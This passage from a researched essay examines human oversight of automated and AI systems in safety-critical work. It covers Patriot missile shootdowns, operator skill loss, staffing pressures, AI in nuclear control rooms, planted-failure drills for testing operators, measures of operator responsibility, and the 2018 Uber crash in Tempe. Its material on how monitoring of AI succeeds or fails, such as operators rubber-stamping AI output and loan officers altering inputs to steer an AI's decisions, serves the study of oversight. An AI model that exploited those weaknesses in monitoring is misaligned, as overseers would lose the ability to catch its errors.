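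*Machine Failing* (2024) instead emphasises how the military buys and develops software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases. Hawley's account is compatible with this, because he traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. He also has some stake in the training explanation, having warned about the problem in 1992. The Defense Science Board blamed faulty identification equipment and poor communications as well as the Patriot's largely automatic operation. Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado, because even a sceptical crew would have had little evidence that it was friendly. Training would probably have helped more in the second shootdown, where the tactical director either didn't know or forgot what the order would do.

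The Patriot units also lost much of their authority after the shootdowns. The Air Force barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, a rule that was impractical against a ballistic missile. The Army changed its software, added a command post with a fuller view of the airspace and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley saw similar mistakes in a 2006 test of the new software. The crews had completed their scheduled training events without reaching the required standard.

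### Skill loss and practice

The Patriot crews lost skills that they had stopped practising. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in simulators to find out which skills fade. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised, but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The study had no earlier measurements of the pilots' skills, so it can't show how much each pilot had lost.

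In a study that Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In these examinations, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

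The fall of six percentage points is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but skill loss isn't the only possible cause. The patients may have differed, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of evidence on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found no other direct measurement of skill loss and treated this one as a signal that needs further testing.

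A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed 4,712 patients over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In examinations without AI, detection rates held steady among doctors who had started with a low rate and rose faster than expected among the better doctors. Regular practice without AI may not explain the result, because the Polish doctors also went on doing some examinations without it.

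The editorial *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese results, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The AI may have drawn their attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so it's also possible that those with more serious disease were more often examined in the rooms without AI, although the editorial describes the groups as well matched.

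Even if the Polish decline is real, AI could still find more adenomas overall. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital's detection rate rose 14.4 points in examinations with AI and fell 6 points in those without it, the hospital would find fewer adenomas only if AI was unavailable for more than about 70% of examinations. A better average is less reassuring in a control room, because the AI may stop working in the same emergency in which the operator's own skill is essential.

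Both colonoscopy studies also looked at doctors who had learned the job without AI, so neither can show what happens to people who have always worked with it. Bainbridge was worried about that later generation.

Regular manual practice is the simplest remedy. The results from pilots suggest it should exercise thinking as well as physical control. For example, an air traffic controller could predict conflicts for half an hour before looking at the tool's predictions. Managers will usually schedule this practice for quiet periods, when mistakes are least likely to cause harm, so it gives operators little experience of handling a busy sector alone.

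Simulators can provide that practice, including for failures too dangerous to create in real work. But instructors often repeat a few standard failures, and trainees learn to recognise them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that a startled crew may drop well-learned procedures for "the first thing that comes to mind". In one simulator experiment, pilots who had trained with varied and unpredictable failures coped better with a new failure than pilots whose training had been predictable. Even so, Hawley doubts that simulators can fully prepare people for extreme situations, where the operator matters most.

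Rotating operators between jobs with and without AI keeps more of their skills in use, and moving them off a monitoring task restores their attention. British air traffic controllers, for example, generally work no more than two hours before a half-hour break. But people who change jobs too often never become experts. Hawley complained in 2017 that the Army still reassigned Patriot operators before they were fully proficient.

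### Staffing, targets and the time AI saves

Operators can follow their procedures only if enough of them are on duty. Investigators of the Überlingen collision found that the air traffic control company had for years let one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. This had worked until the night of the collision because nothing had gone wrong that required two controllers.

The 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City is a well-documented case of cost-cutting in a control room, although it involved no AI. It killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that one control-room operator was restarting a unit while running two others, after BP had cut a second operator's post. He had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Operators were also used to filling the unit's tower above the level in the written procedure, and on the day a faulty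 gauge hid how far it had overfilled.

AI can lead to the same kind of staffing without anyone deciding to take a risk. Suppose an operator handles seven alerts an hour at six minutes each, so they are busy 70% of the time. AI cuts the average to three and a half minutes per alert, which reduces their busy time to 41%. A manager sees the spare time and raises the load to 12 alerts an hour, which brings the busy time back to 70%. If the AI then fails, 12 alerts need 72 minutes of work every hour, and the operator can't keep up even if their skills haven't declined.

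The manager could instead set the load by what the operator can handle without AI. At nine alerts an hour, the operator would be busy about half the time with AI and 90% of the time without it, which is unpleasant but possible for a while. The organisation would save less but have a working fallback. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A clinic that reduced its staff to match would need almost 80% more reading capacity on a day when the AI was down. Unlike a control room facing an emergency, the clinic could postpone most of that work.

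An organisation that rewards short handling times, as Waymo does in part for its remote agents, gives operators a reason to accept the AI's answer without looking further. This effect is hard to see from outside because quick approvals are correct whenever the AI is.

Penalties for overriding the AI have a similar effect. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong, because her patient's leukaemia could explain the blood count that triggered it. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval but said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. She took the blood sample that the protocol required. The same arithmetic applies as for an AI that acts by default. If the penalty for wrongly overriding the AI is nine times the penalty for wrongly following it, a self-interested operator will override only when more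 than 90% sure that the AI is wrong.

Punishing operators for failing to override a system doesn't solve the problem if the organisation has trained them not to override it. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the missile. An operator who expects punishment both for overriding wrongly and for failing to override learns mainly to avoid making the decision. A fairer policy would be to judge an override by what the operator knew at the time, and to record correct overrides so that managers can see their value.

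### AI in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear power plants have unusually strict procedures and were slow to consider AI. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, recalls that three years earlier the industry didn't mention nuclear power and AI together. Bye sorts possible uses of AI by how directly they affect the reactor.

Some AI could control a single component, such as the water level in a tank. If engineers limit its inputs and outputs, they can test it thoroughly, and a separate safety system can protect the plant if the AI fails. Bye doesn't consider the emergency shutdown system ready for AI. Outside real-time control, plants already use machine learning to decide when equipment needs maintenance, and people usually have time to check the results.

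The control room is a harder case. AI could filter floods of alarms, diagnose faults or guide operators through procedures. But Bye writes that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million, while answers that are right 94% of the time may be good enough in some other fields. Language models can also invent answers. Bye therefore prefers to base the claim that the plant is safe on conventional systems, with AI as an addition.

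That protects the plant from the AI, but not necessarily from changes in the operators. Bye asks whether people who have only monitored will still be able to intervene after a long quiet period, but gives no measurements that would answer the question. Bye recommends designing the operator's role from the start rather than fitting it around finished technology. An AI system can also come to influence reactor operation without anyone planning it. For example, a plant might connect a tool for searching old incident reports to one that advises operators during a fault. The search tool would then need the same scrutiny as any other control-room adviser.

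Vatn and Myklebust (2026) find in *Human factors in the age of AI* that standards written specifically for human factors in modern AI systems are missing, which leaves designers with little formal guidance. They also note that developers keep retraining AI on new data, so there may be no final version to test with users. An operator's training can therefore go out of date when the AI changes, even if the screens look the same.

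### Testing the team with planted failures

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. Airports already use a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners which ones they missed. A control room could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, provided that software or a supervisor blocked any resulting action before it reached the equipment.

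When a drill plants failures in the AI's advice, a correct answer that comes too late has to count as a miss. The organisation should also record how often operators reject correct advice, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted failure. Some of the planted failures should come without any warning from the AI.

Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If the team's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent drills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

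*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If a team catches the planted failure in all 60 drills, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 4.9%. A team that misses one planted failure in 20 would still have almost a 5% chance of passing all 60. For *n* drills without a miss, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

| Drills without a miss | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time needed at one drill a week |
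|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 5 months |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 months |
| 299 | 1.0% | Almost 6 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost 58 years |

A single miss in 60 drills raises the limit to 7.7%. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million drills without a miss, so no plant could test its operators enough to demonstrate the reliability that Bye describes. It doesn't have to, because the operator is only one layer of protection. If the AI gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 cases and operators missed 5% of it, dangerous advice would go uncaught in about five cases in a million. An independent safety system that failed one time in 100 would reduce this to one in 20 million.

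The drills also have to be independent. If six crews each do ten drills, a weak crew is likely to miss several failures and a strong one none, so the 60 results contain less information than one drill from each of 60 crews. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between drills by the same crew, a standard correction makes the 60 drills worth about 21, and the plausible miss rate rises to 13%. Repeating one scenario 60 times shows only that operators can catch that particular failure. After developers retrain the AI, some earlier results may no longer apply.

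Announced drills make a team look better than it is. Managers may put their best people on shift, and everyone arrives rested and alert. The operators also know that something is about to go wrong, so they need less evidence before they act. Suppose an operator can tell wrong advice from right with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.3, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the advice is wrong in half of a drill's cases, an operator using the best threshold catches 98% of the wrong advice. If it is wrong in only one case in 100, the best threshold is stricter, and the same operator catches 56%. The operator is equally skilled and attentive in both situations, and is right to be more suspicious in the drill.

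Surprise drills avoid much of this, but they work only if they are too rare for people to expect, so results accumulate slowly. The results can also be embarrassing. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley reported in 2017 that crews in tests still made the old mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

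## How much of the outcome the operator determines, and how responsible operators feel

An operator can pass every drill and still change very little of what the system does in normal operation, because the AI is usually right and the operator usually agrees with it. The operator's causal responsibility may therefore be much smaller than their job description suggests. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to quantify this responsibility. They define the operator's share as the part of the final action that could not be predicted from the AI's output.

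### Measuring the operator's share

The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how hard something is to predict. If an event happens with probability *p*, the entropy is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no event can have. An event that happens 90% of the time is easier to predict, so its entropy is lower, at 0.47 bits. An event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

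Suppose an operator has to decide whether to act. Let *X* be the operator's action and *Y* the AI's output, which is either an alert or silence. *H(X)* is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only how often the operator acts. *H(X|Y)* is the average uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the AI's output. The operator's share is

*H(X|Y) / H(X)*

The operator's share in determining the outcome is 0 if the operator always does what the AI indicates, and 1 if the AI's output doesn't help predict what the operator will do.

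For example, an operator might follow the AI in 90% of cases, acting on 90% of alerts and in 10% of cases without one. If the AI raises an alert half the time, the operator also acts half the time, so *H(X)* is 1 bit. Knowing the AI's output reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, which gives the operator a share of 47%. If the operator follows the AI 99% of the time, the share falls to 8%. The share is as high as 47% for an operator who overrules the AI only one time in ten because it reflects how hard it is to predict which cases those will be.

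The numerator also equals *H(X,Y) − H(Y)*, where *H(X,Y)* is the entropy of the action and the output together. In the 90% example, this is 1.47 − 1 = 0.47 bits. The preprint on Douer and Meyer's experiments mistakenly gives *H(X,Y) − H(X)*. The two formulas agree in this example because *H(X)* and *H(Y)* are both 1 bit, but they usually differ. If the operator acted on half of the alerts and never without one, the correct share would be 62%, but the misprinted formula would give 85%.

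Douer and Meyer predicted the operator's share of the outcome for a particular system by assuming that the operator makes the best possible use of the AI's alerts. The share depends mainly on how the operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, compares with the AI's. It drops below 20% once the AI is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero beyond three times. If both are equally good, the share is 40% to 60%. It rises to 60% to 80% if both are equally poor, because a poor AI's alert adds little to what the operator already knows.

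Douer and Meyer applied this to weapons that need a person's approval to fire. They concluded that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has much influence. They also found that, if one ignores time, the operator determines the same share of the outcome with a button to approve an attack as with a button to veto it.

The measure gives strange results for some kinds of operator. Someone who tosses a coin and ignores the AI has a share of 100%. Someone who always does the opposite of what the AI indicates has a share of zero, because their actions are perfectly predictable from its output, even though they reverse every decision. For an operator who vetoes everything, the share is undefined because *H(X)* is zero. Few real operators behave like this, but these cases show that the share measures independence from the AI rather than skill, so a high share can be a bad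 sign.

### Students who kept too much of the decision

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students who played the part of factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and a coloured light showed the AI's verdict. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. The researchers varied the overlap so that half of the students had a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with a weak AI and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 trials with each were mainly for practice.

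| Student's d′ | AI's d′ | Best share, from the model | Measured share | Best combined d′ | Measured combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model's predictions were fairly close except when a weak student worked with a strong AI. Those students should have determined 12% of the outcome but determined 46%. This extra influence is why they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

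Another 30 students, all with a sensitivity of 1, repeated this condition and took a share of 43%. Their average thresholds imply that they overruled the AI in about 10% of trials and were wrong in about 60% of those. With the best thresholds, they would have overruled it in less than 2% of trials.

The same 30 students also worked with an AI that was just as sensitive but that the researchers had set to miss as few defective items as possible, even if it raised many false alarms. It caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones, so only about half of the items with a red light were defective. According to the model, the students' best share of the outcome rose from 12% to 73%, because they had to judge most of the flagged items themselves. Their actual share was 85%. The excess came mainly from items with a green light, 99% of which were good. The students' average threshold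 implies that they still rejected about 14% of these items, when they should have rejected almost none.

How much of the outcome an operator determines therefore depends on which errors the AI's designers most wanted to avoid, as well as on whether the operator or the AI is the better judge. If the designers worry much more about misses than the operator does, their system will leave the operator more of the decisions and more work.

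The experiments test the arithmetic fairly but don't closely resemble work in a control room. Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and the students, mostly engineering undergraduates, learned at once whether they had been right. Controllers may wait months for a real conflict that the software has missed, so they have much less chance to learn how good the software is.

### Changing conditions and short deadlines

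The calculation also assumes that the operator, the AI and the traffic behave the same way throughout. Suppose an operator follows the AI 80% of the time when traffic is light and 99% of the time when it is heavy, and makes equal numbers of decisions in each. A calculation for the whole shift gives a share of 48%, but the share in heavy traffic, when an accident is probably most likely, is only 8%. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the measure at different times to see whether it stabilizes. That would help with a learner, but less with an operator whose workload rises and falls every day.

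Time pressure is a bigger problem, and Douer and Meyer left it for future work. In the earlier queueing example, an operator who was busy 70% of the time could answer only 26% of the AI's proposals within 20 seconds. Under management by exception, the AI's output takes effect whenever the operator doesn't answer in time. If the operator follows the AI in 90% of the cases they do answer, the final action differs from the AI's output only 2.6% of the time. The operator's share of the final action falls from 47% to 17%.

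Management by consent reveals a flaw in the formula. With the same operator and deadline, nothing happens in the 74% of cases that get no answer, and the formula puts the operator's share at 86%. Most of the unpredictability behind that figure comes from the queue. The formula attributes everything that the AI's output doesn't explain, including delays and dropped connections, to the operator, because the model has no other source of variation. An engineer who used it to compare the two arrangements would conclude that the operator had far more control under consent, even though the operator didn't answer in most cases.

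An operator's average share in determining outcomes can mislead even when it is correct, because the measure doesn't account for how serious each case is and weighs a routine approval and a near miss equally. If an operator overrules the AI once in 10,000 decisions, and the AI raises alerts half the time, the operator's share is about 0.15%. If that one override prevented a collision, the operator determined the whole outcome in the only case that mattered, but a manager who saw only the average might conclude that the job is pointless.

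### Judging one past event

After an accident, investigators want to assess a single decision, and an average over thousands of decisions is of little help. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two measures of the operator's responsibility in a single event. If the AI carried out the action without the operator, the operator's contribution was zero. Otherwise, investigators estimate how likely danger was from only the AI's output, from only what the operator saw, and from both together.

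The operator's share in forming the information is

*D(both, AI) / [D(both, AI) + D(both, operator)]*

where *D* is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are incompatible. The operator's share is high when the combined estimate is close to the operator's own and far from the AI's.

The other measure is how reasonable the action was:

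*e^(U − U\*)*

Here *U* is the expected value of the action the operator chose, and *U\** is that of the best available action. The result is 1 for the best action and close to 0 for a much worse one.

In Douer and Meyer's example, one case in five is dangerous, and the AI is somewhat more sensitive than the operator (2.0 against 1.5). The AI raises an alert, which alone would make danger 72% likely. But what the operator sees looks very harmless, and alone would make danger 1% likely. Together they make danger 8% likely, so the operator dismisses the alert, but the danger is real.

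The operator's share in forming the information is 79%, even though the AI is the better judge on average, because the operator's evidence in this case was so strong. A correct decision is worth 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. Dismissing the alert therefore had an expected value of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for acting on it, and scores 1 for reasonableness. The operator contributed most to a decision that turned out to be wrong, but it was still the right decision on the evidence, with an 8% chance of being wrong. It is useful to separate how much the operator contributed from how reasonable the decision was, because people who know how a case ended tend to merge the two.

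The reasonableness score depends on the units used for costs and benefits, which is a technical weakness because there is no agreed scale. In another case that Douer and Meyer describe, an action slightly worse than the best one scores 78%. If an investigator switched to a smaller currency, multiplying every cost and benefit by ten, the same action would score about 9%. The ranking of the actions would not change, but a court that heard "9% reasonable" would probably think much worse of the operator.

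Investigators would also have to reconstruct what the operator saw and how strongly it indicated danger. That may be possible for a recorded radar screen, but it is much harder for a glance out of a cockpit window. The calculation then assumes that the operator combined all this information perfectly, even if they had ten seconds and spent six of them on another alarm. A fairer version would include only the information a competent person could have taken in before the deadline.

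### Spoiled milk

The gap between calculated responsibility and people's opinions of it is easiest to see in a small case. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examined a cheese factory in Israel where the automation was a simple sensor.

The factory has 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that one is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. Going to look inside a container takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production.

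There are about 144 alerts a day, and only about one in 3,900 is false. Operators thought they could correctly judge whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects that a container still has milk in it, the chance that it does is only about 0.2%. The expected loss from flushing it is then 11 shekels, compared with 748 from checking it, so the best policy is to obey every alert. The actions of an operator who does so are perfectly predictable from the sensor, which makes the operator's share of the outcome zero.

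The researchers asked five employees to judge an operator who had flushed a full container during a busy morning, which cost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among them thought this operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker rated the responsibility at or near 100%. In another scenario, the operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the container really was empty. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay.

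Douer and colleagues compare this to a well-known bias, the tendency to explain other people's mistakes by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the employees also had a reason that doesn't show in the average. In the scenario with the large loss, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew that should have strongly doubted the alert. The supervisor thought the operator should have called to ask.

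That criticism is fair only if the operator had reason to suspect this particular alert. Calling about every alert would mean almost 3,900 calls a month to save one container, so each call would have to cost less than 1.3 shekels to be worthwhile. It would be better if the control system showed when each container was last filled. The researchers describe the five responses as anecdotal.

Outsiders may be especially likely to hold a person responsible when the other party is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that observers see an AI as constrained by its programming and assigned role, so they shift responsibility to the person, who seems freer to have acted differently.

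### How much responsibility operators feel

The students in the inspection experiments had a fairly accurate sense of their own contribution. After using each AI, they rated statements about how much they had relied on it. On a scale where 7 meant they had contributed most, the weaker students averaged 2.5 with the strong AI and 4.3 with the weak one. The stronger students averaged 3.9 and 4.9. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, these ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured shares.

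That is a correlation between six group averages, and individuals may have judged their own contributions much less accurately. The statements were also about using the AI's advice, so a low score means that a student felt they added little, not necessarily that they didn't feel answerable for the outcome. Students who thought the AI was good felt they had contributed less, and their opinion of the AI explained their ratings better than their actual contribution did. An AI that seems better than it is could therefore make operators feel less responsible even if what they do doesn't change.

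In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about responsibility for harm. They had 274 people recruited online oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a low battery, strong wind or an obstacle. After 30 seconds of each 40-second video, a sound announced the emergency and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing at once. Participants had seven seconds to choose, and a late answer counted as wrong.

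One group could choose any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The action that would save the drone was always available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. People with one option also made faster and more accurate decisions, while accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed between the groups with one and six options, although the paper's abstract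 reports no change.

This suggests that designers can remove some options without making operators feel less responsible, as long as a real choice remains. Faas and colleagues warn against offering a choice in appearance only, such as one between a sensible action and an absurd one. People in the one-option group could also reject the action on offer, but rejecting it could not save the drone. Across all the groups, people rejected every option in less than 2% of decisions.

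### What the drone experiment can't settle

The one-option group was more accurate because of how the experiment was designed. The AI had already picked the right action, so participants could fail only by refusing it or running out of time. If the AI had been right only 80% of the time, participants with one option could have saved the drone in at most 80% of emergencies. So the experiment can't show whether limiting an operator to one action is safe in practice, which depends almost entirely on how good the AI is.

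Which options the AI left may also explain why narrowing them to two didn't help. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Give Me a Choice*, a fuller account of the same experiment, that the wrong actions left selectable were those people had chosen most often in an earlier study, so the AI removed mistakes that few people would have made. The regression results imply that participants with two options got about half of their first decisions right, no better than guessing. Those with six options did about 16 percentage points worse at that stage, so narrowing the choice may have helped beginners a little.

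*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI limited the actions players could take, and the researchers used an algorithm to find how much choice to leave them. Players with the AI did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the AI by itself, so the players evidently added something by choosing among the remaining actions.

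Because the crash in the drone experiment's tenth emergency was unavoidable, all participants judged the same accident, but their ratings are harder to interpret. People with six options felt more responsible for the crash than people with one, although no one could have saved the drone. Their greater sense of responsibility apparently came from having had a choice.

The groups also had different experiences before that crash. Participants learned after every emergency whether they had saved the drone. Those with one option had succeeded almost every time, so when the crash came, they had just obeyed an AI that had never failed before. Many of the others had already crashed drones through their own mistakes and could easily assume that they had done so again. Some of the difference in how responsible the groups felt may come from these earlier experiences rather than from the number of options.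 An experiment in which the single option occasionally failed from the start would help to separate the two effects.

The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and the session typically took 40 minutes. A licensed controller has a duty to the passengers and may feel responsible even for approving the only action on the screen, or may feel less responsible after years of approving single options. All the groups had seven seconds to choose, so the experiment doesn't show whether time pressure makes people feel less responsible.

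### Why the feeling matters

How responsible people feel can affect how carefully they work. *Rethinking personhood and agency* cites psychological research in which people who felt less responsible for an outcome were often more willing to tolerate harm or explain it away. An operator who thinks "the system decided" may follow a questionable recommendation without examining it. If so, limiting operators to one action could weaken the scrutiny they are there to provide.

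The drone experiment offers only indirect evidence on this. Among participants with at least two options, each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale was associated with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. But participants had feedback throughout, and repeatedly saving the drone probably makes people feel more in control. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the one-option group found the work less meaningful and that this gap widened during the session. Task motivation did not differ significantly between the groups, so any harm to performance might take much longer than 40 minutes to appear.

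People may also try to regain influence. Douer and Meyer warn that operators who correctly sense that they have little influence may intervene more than they should, or lose the motivation to act when they need to. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose job had been reduced to entering data into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. The officers started altering the data to get the decisions they wanted. A bank can review a doubtful loan later, but an air traffic controller who entered a false aircraft weight to get a different route from the software would distort every prediction based on that weight, and colleagues might not have time to find out why.

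## Who is blamed and who is liable when harm is not prevented

An operator who feels little responsibility for what an AI system does may still be the person who goes to court when it kills someone. Some philosophers worry that AI will leave nobody to blame, and other critics that the wrong person will be blamed.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible:

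1. People are responsible only for what they can control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator how it will behave, which gives the operator control. If the machine behaves as the manual says, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict it. People often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
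4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since it was installed. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so engineers can't remove all its mistakes in advance.

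The last step of the argument is the weak one. A manufacturer that can't predict which journey will go wrong may still know roughly how often journeys do. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a good average doesn't rule out an individual error. But people are often responsible for risks they knowingly take, even if they can't tell who will be hurt, as when a haulage company sends out lorries with worn brakes. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, but calls this a different point, though it is probably the main one for someone the machine has injured.

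Some harm will still happen after a company has tested its system carefully and warned everyone. Ordinary accidents also happen despite precautions, and Matthias notes that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the argument is much weaker for liability, because under strict liability a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Many AI systems also stop learning before anyone uses them, so their makers can at least test the version that operators will supervise.

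### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different problem, in which someone does get the blame but had little control over what happened. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology:

1. Automation divides control among operators, designers, managers and regulators.
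2. Rules and news reports still treat the operator as the person in charge.
3. After an accident, attention falls on the operator, whose mistake is usually the last one and the easiest to see.
4. The operator therefore gets more blame than their control over events justifies, and the people who limited that control get less.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Information in the control room about the water level was misleading, and managers had tolerated problems with the clogged filter that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems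 but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

Certification can also shift blame to the operator. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the official record lists pilot error and no fault in the autopilot, even if few pilots could have coped.

Elish thinks operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and by the time the first public reports appeared, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the cause.

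Elish offers no way to measure how much blame an operator deserves, which one has to know to show that an operator got too much. An operator who had the time, the information and an easy way to prevent the harm deserves some blame, even if a manager deserves more. Blaming the operator also need not reduce the company's blame, because blame is not a fixed amount. Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their press coverage, mostly American. The article is about how people perceive blame and doesn't analyse legal liability.

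### Meaningful human control

In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons began to call for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose a definition based on an existing theory of moral responsibility:

1. People are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons for acting differently, and if that process was their own.
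2. The process can include a machine as well as a person's mind.
3. The machine's behaviour must therefore respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter to them. This is the tracking condition.
4. At least one person who designs or uses the machine must also understand what it can do, and understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This is the tracing condition.

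A program that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies fails the tracking condition if it is detecting snow instead of the animals. It gets most pictures right because most of the wolves were photographed in snow, but it would label a husky in snow as a wolf. The tracing condition resembles the usual view of drunk drivers, who may be unable to react at the moment of the crash but are responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

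Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that responsibility gaps can happen, but think that better design and training can close them. In one of their examples, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both knows the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use, though with training the commanders could have done both.

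The definition doesn't specify whose reasons a system must respond to or how reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this and say the answer depends on the setting, so two people who accept their theory can disagree about whether a particular car or weapon satisfies the definition. The tracing condition also requires only one suitable person, who could be an engineer far from the control room, unable to help an operator who has half a second to act. A company might even appoint someone as the responsible person mainly to have someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that use of their theory because they want the person to be able and motivated to prevent harm.

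### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the operator instead.

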